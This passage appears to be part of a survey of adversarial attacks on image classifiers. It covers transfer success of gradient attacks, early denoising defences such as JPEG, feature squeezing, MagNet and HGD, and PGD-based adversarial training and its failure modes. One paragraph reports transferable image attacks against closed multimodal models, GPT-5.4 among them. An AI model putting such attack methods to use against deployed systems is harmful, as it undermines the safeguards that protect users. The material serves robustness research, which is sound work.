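Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) made the largest recent comparison in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, running more than a hundred attacks under common settings. They computed the untargeted attacks on ResNet-50, with Dong and colleagues' budget of 16 and ten steps of 1.6. The table gives success rates in per cent for selected targets. ViT and Swin are vision transformers, a family of networks that became common after 2020, and HGD and DiffPure are denoising defences. The last row gives averages over all 12 targets other than ResNet-50.

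| Target | FGSM | BIM | MI-FGSM | MEF | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 99.8 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 95.3 | 98.8 |
| Inception v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 | 91.4 | 98.7 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 | 68.4 | 90.6 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 | 88.3 | 96.3 |
| HGD | 8.8 | 5.9 | 17.9 | 86.7 | 98.1 |
| DiffPure | 15.8 | 8.7 | 13.3 | 44.3 | 88.9 |
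| Average of 12 targets | 28.7 | 21.7 | 33.1 | 75.7 | 90.4 |

The 2017 pattern still holds with these settings. BIM transferred worse than FGSM to all 12 targets, and MI-FGSM beat FGSM on all of them except DiffPure. Wang and colleagues attribute BIM's poor results to overfitting. But they ran BIM with short steps, which keep its perturbations small, so their experiment can't show whether overfitting or the small perturbations caused the poor results.

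The gap between these three attacks now looks small compared with later progress. MEF and OPS are also iterative attacks, but they don't rely on the gradient at a single point. MEF samples points around the current image to find a region where the loss is high throughout, so a slightly different network is likely to make the same mistake. OPS combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image. Averaging these gradients removes much of what is specific to one network, and OPS reached an average of 90.4% from a single source model. Testing a defence only on transferred FGSM or BIM images is therefore a weak test by current standards.

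Momentum is still useful in newer methods. *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (2025) compares one attack on several source networks with and without it. Momentum raised the average success rate from 30.5% to 40.3% on nine vision transformers, and from 21.3% to 44.3% on eight convolutional networks. However, *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) states that running too many iterations can accumulate too many past gradients and reduce transfer, unless the attack keeps adding new source models.

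Targeted attacks need many more steps, and Wang and colleagues used 300 instead of ten. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested the number of steps on six commercial models that take both images and text, including GPT-5.4. The average success rate rose from 69.5% with 100 steps to 85.5% with 300, then fell to 82.5% with 400 and 84.5% with 500. With only 100 image pairs per model, the small decline after 300 steps may be chance. The large gain before it is much less likely to be, which suggests that in this test, taking more steps made the attack better at fooling unseen models.

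## The first denoising defences and why they looked strong (2014–2018)

Iterative attacks did badly in tests of transfer between networks. Kurakin and colleagues also found that ordinary image processing, such as printing a picture or saving it as a JPEG, often undoes an attack, and undoes iterative attacks far more often than FGSM attacks. This made cleaning the input look like a promising defence.

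### Adversarial images on paper

Kurakin and colleagues wanted to know whether adversarial examples would still work through a camera. They printed clean and adversarial images on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, deliberately leaving the lighting, angle and distance uncontrolled. They then cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to the same Inception v3 network they had attacked.

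They defined the destruction rate to measure the effect of this or any other transformation. Among images that the network classifies correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, it is the fraction that the network classifies correctly again after the transformation. If an attack fools the network on 80 images and photographing them restores the right answer on 20, the destruction rate is 25%.

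Each experiment used 102 images, either chosen at random or pre-selected. For the pre-selected images, the attack had worked before printing and the network had assigned at least 80% confidence to its wrong answer. The table gives top-1 destruction rates in per cent.

| Attack | Pre-selected, ε = 16 | Random, ε = 16 | Pre-selected, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.1 | 12.5 | 49.5 |
| BIM | 60.0 | 40.4 | 80.8 |
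| Least-likely class | 87.5 | 72.2 | 93.1 |

For both iterative attacks at ε = 16, printing and photographing repaired more of the pre-selected images than of the random ones. For FGSM, they repaired fewer of the pre-selected images, as one would expect given the network's high confidence about them. Kurakin and colleagues suggested that iterative attacks reach very high confidence by fitting the pixel values to each other very precisely, and that printing and photographing destroy this fit.

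They then tried simpler transformations on 1,000 images, again with a budget of 16. Changes to brightness and contrast undid less than 5% of FGSM and BIM examples and less than 20% of least-likely-class examples. Blur, random noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80–90% of examples from the iterative attacks, but none undid every example.

Finer perturbations are more fragile for the same two reasons that probably make them transfer badly. BIM's perturbations are usually smaller than FGSM's at the same budget, so the same amount of blur or rounding removes a larger part of them. And if an iterative attack has overfitted to a small region where the network is wrong, a slight shift in any direction may move the image out of that region.

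The three attacks rank in the same order here as in the transfer experiments because a camera followed by a classifier is in effect a different classifier from the one the attacker used. The same is true of a denoiser followed by a classifier. An oblivious attack on a defended network is therefore a transfer attack, and the methods that are strongest against the undefended network may look weak in this test.

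### The denoising autoencoder

Gu and Rigazio (2014), in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, had already tried to train a network to remove the perturbation. They used an autoencoder, a network that squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer and then tries to rebuild it. Theirs took the 784 values of an MNIST digit, reduced them to 256 and then 128 numbers, and expanded these back to 784. It works as a defence like this:

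1. Attack the classifier on the training images. Each clean image x now has an adversarial partner x*.
2. Feed x* to the autoencoder, which returns a reconstruction x̂.
3. Compute a reconstruction loss, such as the sum of the squared differences between x̂ and the clean image x, and adjust the autoencoder's weights to lower it.
4. Do the same with clean images as both input and target, so that the autoencoder learns to leave them alone.
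5. At test time, fix the weights, pass every incoming image through the autoencoder and give the result to the unchanged classifier.

The narrow layer's 128 numbers can't describe every possible arrangement of 784 pixels, so the autoencoder has to rely on regularities in how digits look. Its output tends to leave out perturbations that don't fit those regularities.

Gu and Rigazio tested four digit classifiers, which misclassified nearly all adversarial images without the autoencoder. Adding it cut the error rates on these images to between 2.2% and 9.2%, even when it had been trained on adversarial examples from a different classifier. Error on clean digits rose by at most about 0.3 percentage points. An autoencoder trained only on images with Gaussian noise did nearly as well, with error rates between 4.9% and 11.5%, so the defender didn't need to know the attack.

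Gu and Rigazio then attacked the defended system. An autoencoder and a classifier joined end to end form a longer neural network, and backpropagation can compute gradients through both. The new adversarial examples needed less distortion than those for the classifier alone: the average fell from 0.095 to 0.038 for the convolutional classifier, and from 0.084–0.098 to 0.043–0.051 for the other three. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder would therefore have found the defended classifier easier to attack than the undefended one. Gu and Rigazio attributed this to the autoencoder having learned to reproduce pixels without any knowledge of the classification task, which left it with blind spots of its own. They concluded that an attacker can always backpropagate through a preprocessing step, and turned to changing how the classifier itself was trained.

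So the main objection to denoising defences was in print by the end of 2014. Most of the well-known ones came later.

### JPEG compression

JPEG is appealing as a defence because it was designed to discard details that people don't notice. As Das, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2017) explain in *Keeping the Bad Guys Out*, it separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at a lower resolution. It then cuts the image into small squares and describes each square as a sum of wave patterns, from smooth gradients to fine ripples. Finally, it rounds the strength of each pattern, most coarsely for the fine ripples, and decompression can't recover the detail this removes.

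In *A study of the effect of JPG compression on adversarial images*, Dziugaite, Ghahramani and Roy (2016) noted that networks learn from photographs stored as JPEGs. They reasoned that a perturbation would probably push an image outside the set of images JPEG produces, and that compressing it again might bring it back. Their network was 58% accurate on clean ImageNet images. FGSM with a budget of 1 level out of 255 cut this to 23%, and compression restored it to 48%. With larger budgets, compression raised accuracy only from 11% to 26% (budget of 5) and from 9% to 17% (budget of 10).

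Dziugaite and colleagues also ran a control in which they took the changes that JPEG had made to each adversarial image, shuffled them randomly among the pixels and added them back. Accuracy fell to 7%, which is worse than with no defence. JPEG's benefit at small budgets therefore came from where it made its changes and not simply from disturbing the image. They tested only FGSM and still called JPEG "far from a solution".

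Das and colleagues were more optimistic. They tested different amounts of compression on CIFAR-10 and a set of German traffic signs, using FGSM and DeepFool, an iterative attack that looks for the nearest boundary between classes. Moderate compression made both attacks less successful, but heavier compression distorted the images enough to cause errors. Retraining the network on compressed images, which they called vaccination, reduced these errors. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported gains against BIM as well as FGSM, and attributed them mainly to the suppression of fine detail. But this explanation only covers ordinary attacks, which put their perturbations in that detail. An attacker who expects compression can use the coarser patterns that it keeps.

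### Feature squeezing

In *Feature Squeezing* (2017), Xu, Evans and Qi argued that images contain far more detail than a classifier needs, and that the excess gives attackers more opportunities to fool it. One of their defences reduces the number of levels a pixel can take. To reduce an image to i bits, they multiply each value (between 0 and 1) by 2ⁱ − 1, round to the nearest whole number and divide by 2ⁱ − 1.

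Four-bit squeezing reduces the usual 256 levels to 16, spaced 17 apart. The values 121 and 126 both round to 119, so a perturbation of 5 disappears. But 127 also rounds to 119 while 128 rounds to 136, so a perturbation of a single level can grow to 17 if it crosses a rounding threshold. Xu and colleagues noted that an attacker could exploit this against one-bit squeezing by drawing a picture in the values 0.49 and 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. The picture looks uniformly grey to a person but becomes pure black and white after rounding.

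Xu and colleagues used squeezing to detect attacks instead of relying on it to repair images. The classifier sees the original image and several squeezed versions, some with fewer colour levels and some smoothed by combining nearby or similar pixels. For each squeezed version, the detector adds up the absolute differences between its class probabilities and those of the original, giving a score between 0 and 2. If the largest score exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image. They chose the threshold so that the system would reject at most 5% of clean training images.

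Against eleven attacks, the best detectors caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They did much worse on the attacks this section covers, catching 21% of FGSM examples and 55% of BIM examples on CIFAR-10, and 43% and 64% on ImageNet. Six of the eleven attacks were variants of one by Carlini and Wagner that searches for very small perturbations, which squeezing is good at removing. Xu and colleagues suspected that FGSM and BIM evaded detection more often simply because their perturbations were larger.

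Unlike most of their contemporaries, Xu and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the defence, though only on MNIST. The attacker searched for an image that fooled the classifier and kept the detector's score low. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack succeeded on 68% of images, but many of the results were unrecognisable. When Xu and colleagues clipped the perturbations to a budget of 0.3, the success rate fell to 1%.

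That last figure is less reassuring than it looks, because the attack searched without a limit and the clipping came afterwards. A search that clipped after every step, as BIM does, might have found many more examples.

### Transformations that are hard to differentiate

Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, compared five ways of processing an image before classification. Two of them were JPEG and a reduction to three bits. A third averaged the classifier's predictions over 30 random crops, each enlarged to full size, which shifts and stretches the perturbation. The last two were more elaborate:

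- Total variance minimisation discards about half the pixel values at random. It then looks for an image that stays close to the remaining values while varying as little as possible between neighbouring pixels.
- Image quilting rebuilds the picture from a library of a million 5 × 5 patches cut from clean photographs, replacing each patch of the input with a similar one from the library.

Quilting is intuitively appealing because no pixel in the rebuilt image comes from the attacker, although the attacker still influences which patches the algorithm picks.

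Guo and colleagues expected these last two methods to hold up because gradient attacks need derivatives, and it's hard to differentiate through a choice from a library or the solution of a separate optimisation problem. Both methods are also random, so a perturbation has to work for many possible versions of the image at once. Guo and colleagues considered JPEG and bit reduction weaker because these involve no randomness.

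Their first test applied the transformations to adversarial images made to fool an ordinary ResNet-50, which had 76% accuracy on clean images. Accuracy on the attacked images was 40–60% with random crops and 30–40% with total variance minimisation or quilting. When they retrained the network on transformed images but kept the old adversarial examples, quilting stopped 80–90% of the attacks. According to the abstract, the defences eliminated 60% of strong "gray-box" attacks and 90% of strong "black-box" attacks.

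The gray-box attacker had the classifier's architecture and weights but was "unaware of the defense strategy". In the hardest version of the test, this attacker could compute gradients on the retrained network, but without the transformation in front of it. Accuracy under a version of BIM was 44% with cropping, 41% with total variance minimisation and 33% with quilting. Ensemble adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples from several models, gave only 5%.

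Guo and colleagues acknowledged that this comparison was uneven. The attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but only half of each transformation defence. Guo and colleagues left attacks designed against their transformations to future work.

### Moving images back towards the data

Several defences were based on the idea that natural images occupy only a thin surface, or manifold, in the space of all possible images. Adversarial examples lie slightly off this surface, where the classifier has seen no training data, so a defence might work by moving them back onto it.

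Meng and Chen (2017) built *MagNet* on this idea, using autoencoders trained only on clean images. Detectors reject an image if the autoencoder reconstructs it badly, which suggests that it is far from the surface, or if the classifier's probabilities change too much after reconstruction. Another autoencoder, the reformer, reconstructs the images that pass before they go to the classifier. It is meant to handle perturbations too small for the detectors to catch.

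On MNIST, MagNet had an accuracy above 99% against nine of the ten attacks that Meng and Chen tried. This accuracy counts a rejected adversarial image as a success, so it is not comparable with the robust accuracy of a classifier that must label every image. Xu and colleagues compared MagNet with feature squeezing at equal false-alarm rates. MagNet caught 96% of successful attacks on MNIST and feature squeezing caught 79%, but on CIFAR-10 MagNet caught 50% and feature squeezing 62%.

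Two other defences replaced the autoencoder with a generative model, which learns to produce new images like those in its training set. PixelDefend used a model that estimates how likely each pixel value is given the pixels before it. The defence changed the input, within a small limit, to make the whole image more probable. Defense-GAN used a generator, G, that turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. For each input x, it searched for the list z* whose image was closest to x, and the classifier received G(z*) instead of x. *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models* (2019) describes this search as a way to find a close match without the adversarial changes. The search required an optimisation for every image, which made the defence slow and hard to differentiate through.

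### HGD and error amplification

All these methods measure the quality of a cleaned image by its pixels or by how natural it looks. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) found in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser* that these measures can be poor predictors of whether the classifier will label the image correctly.

They first trained a conventional denoiser for ImageNet. It estimates the perturbation and subtracts it, and its training loss is the total absolute difference between the pixels of the cleaned image x̂ and the original x. Direct connections between its early and late layers let fine detail bypass the narrow middle.

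At a budget of 16, this denoiser cut the average distance from the clean image by more than 60%, from 0.0437 to 0.0164. Accuracy barely changed, from 14.4% without the denoiser to 13.8% with it. The same denoiser introduced almost as much error into clean images (0.0150), and the classifier still got 75.3% of those right, so the size of the remaining error can't explain the low accuracy on attacked images. The part of the attack that remained was small, but its direction still harmed classification.

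To see what happened inside the classifier, Liao and colleagues compared its response to the two images at each layer. With fₗ(x) as the list of values that layer l computes for image x, they measured the relative error

Eₗ = ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖ / ‖fₗ(x)‖

where the norm is the sum of absolute values. For the denoised images, the error started low and grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was close to the error from the undefended attack and much higher than the error from random noise. They called this the error amplification effect.

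To solve this, they changed the loss but kept the denoiser's design. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD) minimises ‖fₗ(x̂) − fₗ(x)‖, the distance between the classifier's activations for the denoised image x̂ and the clean image x at a layer l near the output, usually the logits. Training backpropagates this error through the fixed classifier into the denoiser, without using the true labels.

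The table shows percentage accuracy on images that Liao and colleagues made by using FGSM and four-step BIM to attack Inception v3, which classifies the denoiser's output.

| Defence | Clean | ε = 4 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 14.5 | 14.4 |
| Pixel-based denoiser | 75.3 | 20.0 | 13.8 |
| Ensemble adversarial training | 76.9 | 69.8 | 58.0 |
| HGD, using the logits | 76.2 | 75.2 | 69.2 |

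HGD also worked with a classifier it wasn't trained with. At ε = 16, a denoiser trained with Inception v3 gave a ResNet an accuracy of 71.7%, almost as high as the 72.9% from one trained with the ResNet itself. HGD also did well on 250 classes missing from its training data, with an accuracy of 65.7% at the same ε.

Although HGD was a denoiser, its output contained more pixel noise than the adversarial images it was given. It removed part of the attack and added a perturbation that pushed the classifier towards the right answer, so Liao and colleagues called it an "anti-adversarial transformer". A version of HGD won the defence contest at the 2017 NIPS conference, scoring 0.953 against 156 submitted attacks. The runner-up scored 0.924.

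### What the attackers in these tests knew

| Defence | Attacker in the main tests | Name for this attacker | Result when the attacker knew the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder (Gu and Rigazio) | Knew the classifier only | None | Attack succeeded with less distortion |
| JPEG (Dziugaite and colleagues) | Knew the classifier only | None | Not tested |
| Feature squeezing | Knew the classifier only | Static | 68% success on MNIST without a budget |
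| Guo and colleagues | Knew the classifier only | Gray-box | Not tested |
| MagNet | Knew the classifier only | Black-box | Every attack fooled the reformer |
| HGD | Knew the classifier only | White-box | Not tested |

Guo's, Meng's and Liao's groups used three different names for nearly the same oblivious attacker. A reader who compared only the abstracts would conclude that HGD had survived a much harder test than MagNet. Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their white-box attacks should be called oblivious, but their abstract claims without qualification that HGD makes a classifier more robust to white-box attacks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the claim.

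The contest didn't test whether HGD could withstand an attacker who had a copy of it. Each attack had to work against the whole field of defences, so one tailored to HGD would have gained little. HGD had also been trained on 14 kinds of attack, with perturbations of the size used in the contest. Most of these were iterative attacks on several networks, and many competitors were likely to build theirs the same way. Winning showed that HGD was the best defence against the submitted attacks, which was still a real achievement.

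Meng and Chen were the most candid about attackers who know the defence. They reported that an attack on MagNet's classifier and reformer together succeeded every time, and argued that nobody knew how to prevent it. They instead trained many different autoencoders and picked one at random for each session or image, much as a cipher relies on a secret key. Against an attacker who knew the design but not the weights of the autoencoder in use, accuracy rose from 0 to 80%. This protection depends on adversarial examples for one autoencoder failing on the others, which was a risky assumption because such examples transfer well between networks. *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* (2017) broke MagNet within months, and *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses* (2018) did the same to HGD.

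## Projected gradient descent and the failure of single-step training (2016–2026)

After breaking their own autoencoder in 2014, Gu and Rigazio turned from cleaning the input to changing how the classifier learns. Goodfellow and colleagues had a simple way to do that, called adversarial training, in which an attack keeps producing new adversarial examples as the weights change and the network learns from them with their correct labels. This became the main alternative to denoising. But early versions used single-step attacks to save computation, and the resulting networks had almost no protection against iterative attacks.

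### Adversarial training on ImageNet

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to try adversarial training on ImageNet, in 2016. Their procedure for Inception v3 was:

1. Take a batch of 32 training images.
2. Attack 16 of them using the network's current weights, and put the adversarial versions in place of the originals.
3. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the whole batch, with each adversarial image counting 0.3 times as much as a clean one.
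4. Move on to the next batch and attack the updated network.

The attack was a single-step version of the least-likely-class attack, with step size ε. Kurakin and colleagues drew a new ε between 0 and 16 for each image, because networks trained with a fixed ε became robust only to that value.

The table gives top-1 accuracy in per cent, with ε = 16 for all the attacks.

| Test images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
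|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| Single-step least-likely-class | 29.5 | 73.9 |
| BIM | 25.9 | 23.2 |
| Iterative least-likely-class | 0.7 | 1.5 |

The network lost less than four percentage points of accuracy against the single-step attack used in training. It classified only 1.5% of images correctly against BIM, the iterative version of that attack, with the same perturbation budget. This was slightly worse than the undefended network.

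Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples. This took a lot of computation, reduced accuracy on clean images and added no robustness, and they suggested that much larger networks might be necessary. They were somewhat reassured that iterative attacks transferred poorly, which seemed to protect the network from attackers without access to its weights.

### Label leaking

When the network was trained on FGSM examples, the attack raised its accuracy from 76.6% on clean images to 87.0% on FGSM images at ε = 16.

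FGSM computes the gradient using the true label, so the perturbation depends on that label. If the perturbations for one class share a recognisable pattern, the network can learn to classify images by that pattern instead of by their content. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with the single-step least-likely-class attack, which never uses the true label; accuracy was 72.0% on adversarial images and 77.3% on clean ones. It also disappeared with iterative attacks, presumably because their perturbations are more varied and harder to recognise.

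Kurakin and colleagues then re-examined the digit classifier from Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 work and found that it leaked labels too, on 79 of 10,000 test images at a budget of 0.3. Nobody had noticed because the attack caused far more errors than it prevented. They advised against using FGSM with the true label to measure robustness, and suggested using the network's predicted label instead.

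### Gradient masking

Label leaking can't explain the gap between 73.9% and 1.5%, because neither attack uses the true label. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) traced the gap to the gradients.

A network can reach a low loss on single-step adversarial examples in two ways. It can become robust, so that no image within the perturbation limit has a high loss. Its loss can instead become so uneven near each image that a single gradient step goes in a poor direction, even though images with a high loss remain within the limit. This second outcome is called gradient masking. Training can produce either outcome because the weights determine both the network's predictions and the gradient that the attack uses.

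In a one-pixel example, the pixel value a starts at 0 and can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The loss is 1 at a = 0. Its slope is 1 everywhere except between −0.1 and 0.1, where it is −1. The highest loss in the permitted range is 1.8, at a = 1. FGSM computes the gradient at a = 0, so it moves the wrong way, to a = −1, and lowers the loss to 0.2.

If the attacker spends half the budget on a random step before computing the gradient, the pixel lands on 0.5 or −0.5, where the slope correctly points upwards. The remaining half-step moves it to 1 or 0, respectively, giving a loss of 1.8 or 1. Both are better for the attacker than 0.2.

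Tramèr and colleagues used the same idea for an attack on real networks, here in its least-likely-class form:

x′ = x + α · sign(r)

x* = x′ − (ε − α) · sign(∇J(x′, y_LL))

Here r is a list of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and α was half of ε. On Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the ordinary single-step attack caused an error rate of 26.6%. Adding the random step first raised the rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps of the same size caused a lower error rate, 58.3%, so a first step along the gradient at the original image helped the attack less than a step in a random direction. On an ordinary Inception v3, two gradient steps caused an error rate of 86.3%, compared with 80.0% for the random step followed by a gradient step.

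Tramèr and colleagues also compared the loss from a single step with the highest loss that an iterative attack could find. The single step reached 19% of that maximum on the ordinary network and 7% on the adversarially trained one. The gradients' average size rose from 0.10 to 0.17, so the single step did worse because of their direction. Single-step examples made on an undefended Inception v4 fooled the adversarially trained network 36.3% of the time, compared with 26.6% for examples made on that network itself. As with Goodfellow and colleagues' digit classifier, the attack with less access did better, which is a warning sign that an evaluation has gone wrong.

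Tramèr and colleagues' remedy was ensemble adversarial training, in which some of the adversarial examples come from other networks with fixed weights. The network being trained can't influence those networks' gradients. On Inception v3, the highest error rate across a set of transferred attacks fell from 40.8% to 33.4%, but white-box iterative attacks worked about as well as before.

A network trained this way won the first round of the 2017 NIPS contest, before the denoiser HGD won the final. Tramèr and colleagues note that HGD's accuracy, though high on average, was as low as 11.8% on some of the submitted attacks. The defence with the highest worst-case accuracy perturbed images randomly before classifying them and was at least 53.6% accurate against every attack.

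### Training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, began with the property they wanted the network to have. With θ for the network's weights, the goal is to minimise

the average over all (x, y) of max J(θ, x + δ, y), where the maximum is over every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

In the inner maximisation problem, the attacker looks for the permitted perturbation with the highest loss, and in the outer problem, the defender chooses weights that make that loss small. If the maximum loss for an image is low enough, no permitted perturbation can fool the network on that image. But this guarantee depends on how accurately the inner problem is solved, and FGSM solves it badly when the loss is not close to linear.

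To train the network, the defender needs to know how the maximum loss changes with the weights. For smooth functions, the defender can find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights at the perturbed image. This follows from Danskin's theorem, a standard result in optimisation. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because common network layers are not smooth and no attack reliably finds the exact maximum. Even so, the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily when Mądry and colleagues trained networks this way.

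### Projected gradient descent

They used PGD for the inner problem. With an L∞ budget, the attacker adds a random number between −ε and ε to each value in the image, then runs BIM from there. The clipping after each step is the projection. For a stronger test, the attacker repeats this from new random points, and the image counts as robust only if every run fails.

*Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples* (Liu, Khalil and Khreishah, 2020) calls the random start the only difference between the two attacks. Some papers also use the name PGD when the attack starts from the original image, in which case the two are identical. With an L2 budget, the attacker steps along the gradient itself and projects by shrinking any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

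In the one-pixel example, BIM with steps of 0.08 moves left from 0, passes the small peak at −0.1, and then steps back and forth around it. The loss never gets above about 1.1. PGD starts at a random point and gets stuck in the same way if that point is left of 0.1, but from any point further right it climbs to the maximum at a = 1. That happens in 45% of runs, so ten runs would all miss the maximum only about 0.3% of the time.

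Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different places, but their final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would find a much higher loss, so a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. The experiments gave this conjecture limited support, because they covered only a few networks and images, and because repeating one method from many points can't rule out a weakness that all the runs share.

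### What training with PGD achieved

Mądry and colleagues trained their classifiers against projected gradient descent. For the digit classifier, the attack took 40 steps of size 0.01 with a perturbation budget of 0.3. For the CIFAR-10 classifier, it took 7 steps of size 2/255 with a budget of 8/255. The table gives the accuracy of the trained networks in per cent.

| Attack | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8 |
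|---|---|---|
| None | 98.8 | 87.3 |
| FGSM | 95.6 | 56.1 |
| PGD with the training settings | 93.2 | 50.0 |
| Longer PGD | 89.3 | 45.8 |
| FGSM transferred from a separately trained copy | 96.8 | 67.0 |

Longer PGD means 100 steps and 20 restarts on MNIST, and 20 steps on CIFAR-10. Without adversarial training, the MNIST classifier's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under FGSM alone. On CIFAR-10, testing with FGSM would have overstated the adversarially trained network's robustness by about ten percentage points, and testing with transferred FGSM by more than twenty. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, where the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training.

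Networks trained on FGSM examples with these budgets had no robustness to PGD. Mądry and colleagues found that training against PGD also failed when the networks were very small, as they ended up predicting the same class for every image. This fits Kurakin and colleagues' suspicion that iterative training needs larger networks, although the network they used, Inception v3, was not small.

The MNIST figures are less impressive than they look because, as Tramèr and colleagues point out, rounding every pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. A black pixel with the value 0 can rise only to 0.3 under this budget, and rounding returns it to 0. This crude denoiser works on digits because most of their pixels are already close to black or white, which isn't true of photographs.

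### The cost in gradients

For each batch, training with N steps of PGD takes N passes of backpropagation for the attack and one more to update the weights, while ordinary training takes one in total. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network therefore needed 8 passes per batch and their digit classifier 41, compared with 2 for FGSM training. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) timed the original CIFAR-10 procedure on their own hardware at almost 83 hours. Thorough testing also takes a lot of computation. Their evaluation used 50 steps and 10 restarts, or up to 500 gradients per image.

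Wong and colleagues showed that FGSM training could work after all if the attack started from a random point in the permitted range. The attacker draws each value of the perturbation between −ε and ε, takes one step of size α, and clips the result to the same range. The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. All the networks used the same techniques to speed up training.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under PGD (%) | Minutes |
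|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18 | 0.00 | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14 | 38.86 | 7.9 |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 8/255 | 85.32 | 44.01 | 12.3 |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 10/255 | 83.81 | 46.06 | 12.2 |
| FGSM from a random point, α = 16/255 | 86.05 | 0.00 | 12.1 |
| PGD with 7 steps | 82.46 | 50.69 | 68.8 |

"Fast is better than free" describes its FGSM training in the abstract as being as effective as PGD training. That is true against the 45.8% robust accuracy published by Mądry and colleagues, but PGD training was still more than four points better when given the same speed-ups, mainly a different learning-rate schedule and lower-precision arithmetic. These speed-ups also account for most of the time saved. With them, PGD training took 17.5 minutes to reach 45% robust accuracy and FGSM training took 6.3.

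### Catastrophic overfitting

The two zeros in the table are cases of what Wong and colleagues called catastrophic overfitting, in which FGSM training progresses normally at first and then the network suddenly loses all its robustness to PGD. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) recorded one such collapse on CIFAR-10 in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*. Around the 23rd epoch (a pass through the training set), accuracy under PGD dropped from 40.1% to 0.0%. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, which on its own would have looked like a sudden improvement.

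To see what had changed, they measured gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget around it. A value of 1 means the two gradients point the same way, as in a linear model, and 0 means they are at right angles. Alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within an epoch, which showed the onset of the gradient masking that Tramèr and colleagues had found.

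The same collapse can happen in a shallow network. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer and four filters (small patterns of weights that the network slides across the image). One filter had become an edge detector that strongly amplified small amounts of noise. When they set this filter to zero, gradient alignment recovered from 0.08 to 0.71.

Wong and colleagues thought the random start helped because it trained the network on perturbations of every size within the budget, instead of only the extremes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with PGD but setting every value of the final perturbation to −ε or ε. Robust accuracy was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so the variety made no difference.

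One proposed explanation for the benefit of a random start is that it shortens the perturbation. Some pixel values start on one side of the original and step towards the other, so they end up short of the limit. With α = 10/255, the average L2 length is about the same as for plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Training with that smaller step and no random start gave a robust accuracy of 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start. Full-sized FGSM steps gave 36.35%, even with training stopped at the best moment. Shorter steps help because the error in FGSM's linear approximation of the loss grows roughly with the square of the perturbation's length.

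Shortening the step delays the collapse but does not prevent it. With a random start, training worked up to a budget of 9/255 instead of 6/255, but robust accuracy was again zero at 10/255. The collapse also returns with longer training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that a random start delayed it from the 20th epoch to the 70th.

There are several better remedies:

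- Andriushchenko and Flammarion's GradAlign adds a penalty to the training loss when gradient alignment is low. It prevented the collapse even over 200 epochs, but training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.
- *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) switches to PGD for a few batches whenever the collapse begins. The network then recovers, even if the FGSM steps have no random start.
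- Liu and colleagues spread an iterative attack over successive epochs, with one step in each. On CIFAR-10 this saved up to 76% of the training time of iterative methods, with a loss of accuracy below 3.78%.

Early stopping is the simplest option, but its clean accuracy in the table is only 71.14%. Adding a second gradient step does not always prevent the collapse either. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw it when training with two-step PGD at larger budgets.

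### When PGD itself misleads

PGD attacks exposed the failure of single-step training, and papers on new defences soon used PGD as their main test. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) showed that this test could also fail, by missing successful attacks and so overestimating a defence's robustness.

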